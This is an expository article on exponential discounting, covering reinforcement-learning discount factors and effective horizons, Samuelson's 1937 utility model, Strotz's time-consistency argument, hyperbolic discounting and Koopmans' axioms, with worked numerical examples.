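# Exponential discounting and horizon criteria, from Samuelson and Koopmans to the reinforcement-learning discount factor

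## Reward streams, discount factors and horizons

Exponential discounting is a rule for comparing rewards that arrive at different times. It multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed number, the discount factor, for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 81%. Economists use the rule to model how people save and to compare investments with distant payoffs. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more numerical rewards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) traces reinforcement learning's discounted sum of rewards to a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937.

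An agent can instead rank its options by the average reward per step that each yields in the long run, or look for the plan that stays best as the discount factor approaches 1. The choice of rule matters because changing the discount factor alone can change which plan is best.

### Streams and weights

A reward stream is a sequence of numbers r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one for each step of time, where each number measures how good the outcome at that step is. An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices: a person, a firm, a program. To rank two streams the agent needs to turn each into a single number, and exponential discounting does so with the discounted sum

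V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t, with 0 ≤ γ < 1,

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts. As γ nears 1, a reward a few steps off counts almost as much as one now. A stream that pays 1 at every step forever has the value 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Economists more often express discounting as an interest rate, the discount rate ρ (rho), where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a patient agent has a high γ and a low ρ. At a rate of 5% a year, 1.05 next year is worth 1 today, and γ is about 0.952. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the inverse, ρ = (1−γ)/γ. Some writers on reinforcement learning, including Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use "discount rate" for γ itself, which can confuse readers who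 move between the two fields.

Discount weights need not shrink exponentially. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a discount function as any sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum. The most common case is exponential weights (often called "geometric" in the technical literature), where each weight is the same fraction γ of the one before it.

### Horizons, tasks and policies

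A horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. With a finite horizon of T steps, the agent can add up the T rewards and needs no discount factor. With an infinite horizon, the undiscounted sum may grow without limit. A plan that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a plan that gives 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so the agent cannot rank them by their totals. If no reward exceeds r_max, a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum at or under r_max/(1−γ), which is one reason to discount.

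Reinforcement learning problems divide along similar lines. In an episodic task, such as playing chess, the interaction ends at some point and starts afresh. Each run from start to end is an episode, and its rewards do not carry over into the next. A continuing task has no natural end. Naik and colleagues give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook-style survey, lists four settings: a fixed number of steps, episodes that end in a terminal state, an infinite horizon with discounting, and an infinite horizon with average reward as the objective. A single sum can cover both episodic and continuing tasks if we treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0.

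The standard model behind all four is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and an expected reward r(s, a). Given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions: for each state s it gives a probability π(a | s) of taking each action a. The value function of a policy gives the discounted sum that the agent can expect from each starting state if it follows that policy:

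v_π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π ].

Here E is the expectation over all random outcomes. For a given γ, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Under a finite horizon, the best action generally depends on how many steps remain as well as on the state. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate this with basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds. Under an infinite horizon with a constant γ, the agent faces the same decision problem whenever it reaches a given state, so a stationary policy, meaning one that does not change with time, can be optimal.

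### Effective horizon and half-life

An infinite horizon with γ below 1 behaves in some respects like a finite one, because distant rewards carry little weight. The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the number of fully weighted steps that would have the same total weight. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, offer it as a rule of thumb for the range over which an agent optimises its rewards.

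A second measure is the half-life, the number of steps h after which a reward's weight has fallen by half. It solves γ^h = 1/2, so h = ln(1/2)/ln γ. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses the same formula to set how quickly an algorithm that tries to treat people fairly should discount past allocations. The half-life is always shorter than the effective horizon, by roughly 30% when γ is close to 1.

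Both numbers leave out the tail. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* accounts for it by defining the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The last column of the table uses ε = 1%.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
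| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's choices, because they carry more than a third of the total weight, about 35% at γ = 0.9 and 37% at γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps. If it can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after 100 steps, it waits, because the later reward has a weight of 0.366 and a discounted value of about 1.10. If the delay were 1,000 steps, the later reward would have to be about 23,000 times as large as the immediate one for the agent to wait.

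Dewanto and Gallagher make the same point in terms of accuracy. They calculate how many steps one must add up before the rest of an infinite stream can change the total by no more than a given tolerance. If no reward exceeds 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, their formula gives 917 steps at γ = 0.99, more than nine effective horizons.

Horizons are also easier to interpret than discount factors when γ is close to 1. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels its experiments by effective horizon, and the best settings it reports range from 16 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The corresponding values of γ, 0.9375 and about 0.998, look close even though one horizon is 32 times the other.

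### The length of a step

All the figures so far are in steps, and converting them to seconds or years requires knowing how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, γ = 0.99 halves a reward's weight in 69 years. If a step is a day, the same γ halves it in 69 days, and a reward a year away keeps less than 3% of its weight. An economist's discount factor therefore cannot be compared with a robot's without knowing the step length of each.

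In reinforcement learning, a step often lasts a fraction of a second. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95, which has an effective horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a longer horizon. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the horizon in game time, as the length of a step divided by 1−γ. A step lasted 0.133 seconds, and they report that γ = 0.9993 gave a horizon of 180 seconds (the rounded figures give about 190). A game lasts around 45 minutes, so a reward at the final move carried a weight of less than one in a million at the opening move.

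The dependence on step length causes trouble when engineers change the speed of a controller and leave γ unchanged. An agent that acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If it acts 50 times a second with the same γ, those 100 steps last only two seconds. Tallec and colleagues show that as steps shrink towards zero, an agent with a fixed γ becomes ever more short-sighted in physical time. They propose fixing γ per unit of time and raising it to the power of the step length. In the example, the faster agent then needs a γ of 0.99^(1/5), about 0.998, which restores the horizon to very nearly ten seconds and keeps the half-life in seconds exactly the same.

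De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, follow this practice and give γ per second. For a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, their γ of 0.5 is equivalent to about 0.98 per step, close to the 0.99 that is common elsewhere.

### A choice between two loops

Naik and colleagues use a small MDP to show how γ can affect a decision. The agent has a choice in only one state, where it can go left or right. Each direction leads through a five-step loop back to that state, where the agent chooses again, and this continues forever. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on the other four. The right loop gives a reward of 2 on its last step and 0 on the other four.

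The calculation needs a convention about when discounting begins. The usual one gives the first reward full weight, γ⁰ = 1, so the reward on the fifth step has weight γ⁴. One trip round the left loop is then worth 1, and one trip round the right loop 2γ⁴. Each further trip starts five steps later and is worth γ⁵ times the one before. The value V of always going left therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ⁵V, and the right loop works the same way:

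V(left) = 1/(1−γ⁵) and V(right) = 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵).

The denominators are equal, so only the numerators matter, 1 for left and 2γ⁴ for right. The loops tie when 2γ⁴ = 1, or γ = 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.841. Left is better for smaller γ and right is better for larger γ.

| γ | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.841 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 |

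The right loop's reward is twice as large and comes four steps later, so the agent is indifferent between the two loops exactly when the half-life of a reward's weight is four steps.

The value of γ at which the tie occurs depends on how the time steps are counted. Naik and colleagues describe the larger reward as coming "after five time steps", and reading that as a weight of γ⁵ would put the tie at about 0.871. De Asis and Sutton recommend starting the discount one step earlier for every reward in systems that run in real time. With steps of equal length, that would not change the order of the two values here, because it multiplies both by γ.

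Whether an agent with γ = 0.8 makes a mistake by going left depends on why its rewards are discounted. In the long run it collects 0.2 per step when it could have had 0.4. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments in which discounting is inherent from those in which the designer adds it as part of the solution method. If the process has a 20% chance of stopping for good at every step, γ = 0.8 describes the environment, the larger reward often never arrives, and left is the right choice. An interest rate or a real preference for early rewards would justify going left in the same way. But if the designer cares equally about rewards at all dates and chose γ = 0.8 to keep the sums finite, going left is an error caused by that choice.

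Practitioners tend to treat γ as a setting. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large empirical study, recommends starting at 0.99 and tuning γ for each environment. But Naik and colleagues argue that for learning algorithms that always pick the action with the highest estimated discounted value, changing γ changes the problem being solved, and the two-loop example supports this. OpenAI Five's developers wanted it to win 45-minute games but trained it with a three-minute horizon. The formula for the discounted sum is the same whether such a number is part of the agent's goal or only part of how it computes, so the formula cannot settle which it is.

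## Samuelson's 1937 model and consistent planning

Paul Samuelson used the discounted sum in "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) to show how the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from income could be measured from their choices over time. Constant discounting was one of the assumptions his method needed. Nearly twenty years later, Robert Strotz asked whether a person who discounts the future will keep to their own plans. His answer is still one of the main arguments for exponential weights.

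### Measuring utility from spending over time

An economist can infer which bundles of goods people prefer from what they buy at different prices, but not how strongly they prefer them. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, their purchases do not reveal whether the step from C to B matters more to them than the step from B to A, and infinitely many utility scales fit the same ranking. Samuelson wanted a cardinal scale, which also fixes the relative size of the steps and leaves only the zero and the unit arbitrary, as a temperature scale does.

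Fiévet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs his method from four assumptions. A cardinal utility function U(x) exists for income spent at the rate x, and it stays the same over time. The person discounts future utility at a constant rate. Total utility is the sum of these discounted amounts. And the person allocates spending so as to make that total as large as possible. In continuous time, with ρ for the discount rate (Samuelson wrote π), the total from date 0 to date b is

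J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x(t)) e^(−ρt) dt.

Here e^(−ρ) plays the part of the discount factor γ, and at low rates it is almost equal to 1/(1+ρ).

The person starts with a fixed sum of money, and whatever they have not yet spent earns interest at a rate r. At the best allocation, shifting a little spending from one date to another cannot raise the total. This requires

U′(x(t)) = λ e^((ρ−r)t),

where U′ is marginal utility, the gain from a little more spending, and λ is a constant that depends on the unit of measurement. The economist can observe x(t) and so can work backwards to U′. Suppose that ρ is 3% and r is 5%, and that the person spends at a rate of 100 a year at the start and 110 a year after ten years. Marginal utility at 110 must then be e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of marginal utility at 100. Doing the same for every level of spending traces out U′, and integrating it gives U. To find ρ itself, Samuelson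 proposed looking for the interest rate at which the person spends at a constant rate, since the exponent vanishes when r equals ρ.

The method needs ρ to be a single known number, and Samuelson made it constant for simplicity, "in the first instance". He gave no evidence that people discount at a constant rate. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises an integral of this form, and thought that the limitations "almost certainly vitiate" the analysis even as theory. One limitation is that the model makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment, so the first course of a dinner is worth the same whether or not a second follows. He also disavowed any connection between this kind of utility and welfare, so he was not offering the formula as advice on how much the future should count.

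*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) goes further and claims that the standard discount function follows neither from rationality nor from observed behaviour, and that economists chose it because it is tractable. That is a fair account of Samuelson's motives in 1937. But he also noticed, near the end of the article, that his results would not change if the person discounted afresh from each new date instead of once at the beginning. At every moment they would spend what they had planned. Samuelson called this a "less important point", but later writers used this property to defend the formula.

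### Why delay-based weights must be exponential

A plan is time consistent if the person who judged it best at the start still judges its remaining steps best when they come due, provided nothing unexpected has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked when people's plans are time consistent and concluded that in general they are not.

Strotz's argument depends on separating a date from the delay before it. He imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. Any extra weight he gave that day because it was his birthday would stay the same as the day approached, but any reduction because it was months away would change daily. In his model, the calendar date can affect utility in any way, while the discount weight depends only on delay, so the whole schedule of weights shifts forward as time passes.

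The proof is short when time moves in steps. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be positive weights for rewards 0, 1, 2, … steps away. A person comparing rewards d and d+1 steps away uses the ratio of their weights, w_(d+1)/w_d. One step later, the same rewards are d−1 and d steps away, and the ratio is w_d/w_(d−1). If the ratios differ, there are two rewards whose relative size falls between them, and the person will prefer one at first and the other a step later. To rule this out for all possible rewards, every ratio must equal the same number γ, which makes the weights proportional to γ^d. Exponential weights are also sufficient for consistency, because moving forward one step multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γ, which changes no ranking.

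Strotz called this the "harmony case". Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957, because the relative importance of the two years has not changed. He showed that the result holds without Samuelson's assumption that satisfaction at each moment is independent of other moments. Utility can depend on memories, on anticipation and on many goods at once, as long as the present date enters the problem only through the sliding weights.

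The result does not determine how large γ should be. A person who gives next year 10% of this year's weight is as consistent as one who gives it 99%. Over a finite period, a person who follows Frank Ramsey's view that all dates should count equally is just as consistent. Strotz also saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose weights are not exponential and who is in conflict with their own later wishes. He thought it would be irrational to ignore the conflict when planning.

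### Hyperbolic weights and changes of mind

The best-known alternative to exponential weights is the hyperbolic form 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay and k sets how steeply the weights fall. Its discount rate at delay t is k/(1+kt), so it falls as the delay grows (*Function-coherent gambles*, 2025).

The table measures time in days and sets k = 1. Someone chooses between 100 on one day and 110 on the next, and the rows differ in how far away the earlier day is. The last two columns use exponential weights with γ = 0.9.

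| Days until the 100 | 100, hyperbolic | 110 a day later, hyperbolic | 100, exponential | 110 a day later, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | 100.00 | 99.00 |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | 59.05 | 58.46 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 38.74 | 38.35 |
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 4.24 | 4.20 |

The hyperbolic chooser takes 100 now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. If the weights slide forward with time, this person will plan to wait for the 110, waver when the 100 is nine days away and take the 100 when it arrives. The exponential chooser prefers the 100 in every row, but would prefer the 110 in every row if γ were above 100/110, or about 0.909. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the same pair of choices, in dollars, as one that many people make.

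Such a person can lose much more than 10. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only rewards at the current step and the next one, both at full weight. It can collect one reward, which grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step the agent prefers to wait for the 2/3. At the second step the 3/4 has come within its two-step window, so it waits again. The window keeps moving with it, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to stop at the third step and does. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged like this.

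Strotz described two things people can do when they realise they will change their minds. One is to remove the later choice. His examples include savings clubs that lock money away until Christmas, and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

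Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player. In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and then choose at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at the third step. At the first step its weights on the three dates are 2, 1 and 2, so the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9 and the immediate 4 is worth 8. But at the second step its weights on the two remaining dates are 3 and 1, so it will take the 3, which is then worth 9, rather than wait, which is worth 6. Taking 1 and then 3 is worth only 5 at the first step, so an agent that foresees its later choice takes the 4.

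Lattimore and Hutter prove that a plan from which no later player wants to deviate always exists in their setting, but it need not be unique. The agent with the two-step window has two such plans, one that collects 1/2 at the first step and one that collects 2/3 at the second. Strotz had concluded that, in continuous time, a consistent planner behaves like an exponential discounter whose rate matches the true rate at the present moment. He expected the discrete-time version to be more complex. Lattimore and Hutter construct a discrete-time case in which no set of discount weights would reproduce the planner's choices.

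### Weights that depend on the agent's age

Strotz's theorem rules out everything except exponential weights only because it lets the schedule depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter drop this restriction and allow an agent to use a different schedule at every age. Write d_t^k for the weight that the agent gives, at time k, to a reward that arrives at time t. Their theorem states that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

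d_t^k = α_k d_t^1 for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights at any later time must be a rescaled copy of the remaining part of the original schedule. The proof again uses two rewards sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at the start. The agent must still be indifferent at time k, so the ratio of the two weights cannot have changed, and this holds for every pair of dates. Strotz's result is the special case in which the schedule also shifts forward with time. Each later schedule is then both a shifted and a rescaled copy of the first, which is possible only with exponential weights.

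A much wider range of schedules therefore passes the test. An agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed final date, and none after it, is consistent, although an agent that always counts the next ten steps is not. Even hyperbolic weights can be consistent if the agent measures t from a fixed starting day instead of from the present. On day 30 such an agent still compares 100/31 with 110/32, as it did on day 0, and it waits for the 110 as planned. It also becomes more patient with age. Offered 100 now or 110 tomorrow on day 0, it would have taken the 100. (Weights of 1/(1+t) do not have a finite sum, so with an endless future Lattimore and Hutter must also assume that rewards fade quickly enough.)

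Consistency alone thus gives no reason to keep γ constant over an agent's life. A constant γ follows if we also require the agent to treat equal delays alike at every date. Koopmans later included a closely related requirement, stationarity, among his axioms.

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its first schedule, is at most roughly the accumulated differences between the schedules it uses at successive times. Rounding errors in γ^t therefore cannot cause large mistakes, nor can cutting off a consistent schedule at a sufficiently distant step.

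### Not knowing the risk

Discounting can also reflect the chance that a reward never arrives. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time of losing a reward that has survived so far. A constant, known hazard rate gives exponential weights, as in the earlier example of a process with a 20% chance of stopping at every step. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a hazard rate that is constant but unknown.

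A person who is unsure of the hazard rate h should average the survival probability e^(−ht) over all the rates they think possible. If f(h) is the probability density they give to each rate, the weight on a reward at delay t is ∫ f(h) e^(−ht) dh. For the density f(h) = (1/k) e^(−h/k), which has mean k, the integral equals exactly 1/(1+kt). The average is therefore hyperbolic, even though the weights are exponential for any single hazard rate. High hazard rates contribute almost nothing to the average at long delays, because rewards rarely survive that long, so the low rates mostly determine how fast the average falls.

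Suppose that the chance of losing the reward is either 20% or 1% per step, and that the person thinks both equally likely. A reward one step away survives with probability 0.895, so 110 at the next step is worth 98.5 and the person takes 100 now. The survival probability is 0.3705 over 30 steps and 0.3666 over 31, a ratio of 0.990, so the same person, still choosing now, prefers 110 at step 31 to 100 at step 30. The person makes the same choices as the hyperbolic chooser in the table, but only by multiplying rewards by probabilities.

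This person, however, will not change their mind. If both rewards are still available at step 30, they can be 99.8% sure that the risk is 1%, and 110 at the next step is worth 108.9 to them, so they wait. Learning from survival has divided all the original weights by the same number, 0.3705, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use this to object to Sozou's explanation. They separate two meanings of hyperbolic discounting that writers often confuse. One is that people are more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones, which Sozou's model explains. The other is that a person reverses the same choice as it draws near. Asked in February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, yet when 1 April comes they put it off. A long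 wait without a loss is evidence that the risk is low, so Sozou's model predicts that people become more patient as time passes, but in the tax example they become less patient.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. At first the bird prefers the blackberries, partly because of the chance of getting them soon. As days pass and nothing ripens, that chance shrinks for both bushes, but the loss matters more for the larger reward. In their basic model, if the bird is ever indifferent between the two, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries after it. Switching is part of the bird's best plan from the start, so the reversal is not inconsistent.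 Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that inconsistency appears when animals or people act on urges that evolved for such situations in unusual ones, where reward dates do not follow the normal pattern.

Both accounts attribute the shape of the weights to uncertainty about rewards. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) points out that Sozou's assumptions leave no role for a dislike of waiting itself. If people do have such a dislike, some of the steepness at short delays needs another explanation.

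### How well the model describes people

Later evidence has supported Samuelson's doubts about realism. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reviewed three decades of experiments and field studies and found many patterns of choice that the discounted utility model does not predict. They also found that estimated discount rates vary enormously between studies, and stressed that time preference is only one influence on choices over time.

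Some of the uncertainty in these estimates is mathematical. Fiévet contrasts Samuelson's approach with a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, which concerns choices between single rewards at different dates. If someone ranks such rewards by U(x)γ^t, with U positive, squaring every value preserves the ranking. The same choices therefore fit both U with γ = 0.9 and U² with γ = 0.81. An experimenter who offers one reward at a time must assume something about utility before inferring a discount factor. Sums of several rewards remove the ambiguity, because squaring each term can change which sum is larger.

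A later systematic review, *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014), reports that hyperbolic functions consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well, and that people's hyperbolic discount rates correlate with many kinds of unhealthy behaviour. This is good evidence against a constant γ as a description of how people answer such questions, but weaker evidence that they reverse their decisions. Asking about today and next month in one sitting shows how the weights vary with delay. To see a reversal, the experimenter has to offer the choice again next month, because a person with Sozou's uncertainty or with weights fixed to the calendar would give the same answers in the first sitting as someone who later reverses, but would then keep to them.

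Animal experiments give some support to Strotz's account of precommitment. Dasgupta and Maskin cite 1972 work by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to the patient option, so that they could not switch to the impatient one later. Dasgupta and Maskin also cite findings that birds discount larger rewards less than smaller ones. When experimenters multiply both rewards by the same number, a bird becomes more likely to wait for the later one. If utility is proportional to the size of the reward, neither exponential weights nor hyperbolic weights with a fixed k can produce this, because the common factor cancels.

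Most experiments on people offer money, and researchers disagree about whether choices between dated sums of money reveal how people weigh dated utility at all. Someone who can borrow at 5% should prefer 110 in a year to 100 today even if their γ is 0.8 a year, since a lender will give them almost 105 today against the later payment. Their answers would reflect the interest rate they face, and researchers could infer little about γ from them.

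## Koopmans' axioms and the derivation of a constant discount factor

Samuelson assumed the discounted sum, and Strotz worked out which weights keep a planner consistent. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans instead started from a utility function over endless consumption streams and placed simple conditions on it. He did not assume impatience, but anyone who satisfies his conditions must be impatient in many choices. Adding one further condition implies that the utility function has Samuelson's form, with a constant γ.

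*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) website, compares Koopmans' method to that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had derived expected utility from conditions on choices between lotteries. In both cases the formula follows from conditions on how someone ranks their options, so a debate about the formula becomes a debate about those conditions.

### The five postulates

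A programme is an infinite stream x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where x_t is what a person or a society consumes in period t. The utility U(x) is higher for better programmes, and only the order of its values matters. The notation (a, x) means consuming a in the first period and then following x, starting one period later.

Continuity means that small changes to a programme cannot make its utility jump. For every x and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |U(x) − U(y)| ≤ ε whenever x_t and y_t differ by at most δ in every period. Taking a gram off every daily ration should make a programme only slightly worse. A rule that gives utility 1 to programmes with at least 500 grams every day and 0 to all others breaks this postulate. (Koopmans' own version is slightly stronger, since one δ must serve for all programmes that are exactly as good as x.)

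Sensitivity means that changing the first period can change utility, so U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some a, b and x. Ranking programmes by their long-run average violates this postulate, because changing the first period alone does not change the average of an endless stream. HET Website treats sensitivity as an ethical safeguard against ignoring the suffering of one generation because endless others follow. The postulate is weaker, since it requires only that some change to the first period matters.

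The absence of complementarity between periods requires two things. The ranking of first-period outcomes a and b must not depend on the later programme, so if U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y). The ranking of later programmes x and y must not depend on the first-period outcome, so if U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y). For example, a person's preference for coffee over tea today must not depend on what they will drink tomorrow, and their choice between two pension plans must not depend on what they eat for lunch today.

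Stationarity means that U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). If two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving the rest one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers (3, 1, 1, 1, …) to (1, 4, 1, 1, …) must also prefer (1, 3, 1, 1, …) to (1, 1, 4, 1, …). Koopmans needed this for only one value of a, because the second half of the previous postulate extends it to all others. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra point out in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (2020) that later writers usually combine the two conditions and call the result stationarity.

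The last postulate is that a best and a worst programme exist. If consumption in each period is a share of some maximum ration, the best programme is the full ration forever and the worst is nothing forever. If consumption is measured in money and there is no limit to how much a person could have or want, there is no best programme.

### The recursive form

The postulates first restrict how the present and the future can combine. Suppose that x and y are equally good. By stationarity, (a, x) and (a, y) are then equally good as well, for every a. So the utility of a whole programme depends on its later part only through the utility of that part:

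U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = A(x₀, U(x₁, x₂, …)).

Economists call the function A an aggregator and describe this kind of utility as recursive. Because the ranking of first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, x₀ can enter A through a one-period utility u(x₀).

Samuelson's sum is the special case A = u(x₀) + γU(x₁, x₂, …). Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, define a discount factor for the general case as the rate at which A rises with future utility, evaluated on a programme of constant consumption. This factor can vary with the level of consumption, so a recursive utility function may make the rich more or less patient than the poor.

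Take an example with three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, where today's outcome determines how much the rest counts:

U = x₀ + g(x₀) U(x₁, x₂, …), with g(0) = 0.8, g(1) = 0.9 and g(2) = 0.95.

A stream that begins with 2 and then 0 has utility 2 + 0.76R, and one that begins with 1 and then 1 has utility 1.9 + 0.81R, where R is the utility of everything from the third period on, which is the same for both. If zeros follow forever, R is 0 and the first stream is better, 2 to 1.9. If ones follow forever, R is 10 and the second is better, 10 to 9.6. This reversal is consistent with all five postulates, but no discounted sum with a constant γ can reproduce it, because the shared continuation would add the same amount to both utilities.

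Whether the discount factor is constant or varies with consumption matters for economic growth. Beals and Koopmans study an economy that can consume its output or add it to its capital. The capital stock can stay constant only if the discount factor at the corresponding consumption level, multiplied by one plus the return on extra capital, equals 1. If the discount factor is constant and returns fall steadily as capital grows, at most one positive stock meets this condition. If the discount factor varies with consumption, several stocks may meet it, and the economy's initial capital determines which one it approaches.

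### Impatience without an axiom of impatience

Koopmans claimed that preferences show impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs", and a short argument shows why. Suppose that improving any single period improves the programme. Let P be one bad period followed by good ones forever. P is worse than good periods forever and better than bad periods forever. By continuity, there is some level p between good and bad that, repeated forever, is as good as P.

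Putting a good period in front of P gives a programme that, by stationarity, is as good as one good period followed by p forever. This is better than p forever, and therefore better than P. So the person prefers (good, bad, good, good, …) to (bad, good, good, good, …), which means they prefer the bad period to come later. By the same reasoning, they prefer a single good period in an otherwise bad programme to come earlier.

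Repeating this step shows how quickly the far future can lose its influence. Suppose each period's well-being is measured from 0 to 1, and periods at 0.5 are added one at a time before a programme that stays at 1 forever. Each addition makes the programme worse, and Asheim and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that its utility converges to that of 0.5 forever. It cannot settle any higher, because another period at 0.5 would lower it again. Similarly, adding periods at 0.6 before a programme that stays at 0 forever raises its utility towards that of 0.6 forever. Enough periods at 0.6 followed by 0 forever must therefore be better than the same number at 0.5 followed by 1 forever. If utility is the discounted sum of well-being levels, this takes 23 periods at γ = 0.9 and 239 at γ = 0.99.

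Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson studied a related property in *Stationary Utility and Time Perspective* (1964). According to HET Website, this property is that the utility gap between two programmes shrinks when both are postponed. The size of the gap depends on the scale of U, which the postulates don't fix. The comparison of 0.5 and 0.6 uses only rankings, so it holds on every scale.

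### From the recursion to a constant γ

To get from the recursion to the discounted sum, Koopmans added a stronger independence condition, which he numbered 3′a. The trade-off between the first two periods must not depend on anything after them:

U(a, b, x) ≥ U(c, d, x) exactly when U(a, b, y) ≥ U(c, d, y).

The example with three outcomes violates this condition. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) stress in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* that Koopmans needs the condition to derive the discounted sum.

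The clearest proof is in Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. They begin with programmes that become constant after some date. By stationarity, if the trade-off between periods 0 and 1 is independent of the rest, so is the trade-off between periods 1 and 2, between periods 2 and 3, and so on. A theorem by William Gorman (1968) implies that overlapping independent pairs like these make every group of periods independent of the others. Together with continuity, this gives a sum in which each period has its own function:

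U = v₀(x₀) + v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + a term for the constant tail.

With the first period's outcome fixed, the functions v₁, v₂, v₃, … rank the remaining programmes. By stationarity, v₀, v₁, v₂, … must rank them in the same way. Two sums can give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So there must be one positive number γ such that v₁ = γv₀, v₂ = γv₁ and so on. If u denotes v₀, then v_t = γ^t u for every period t.

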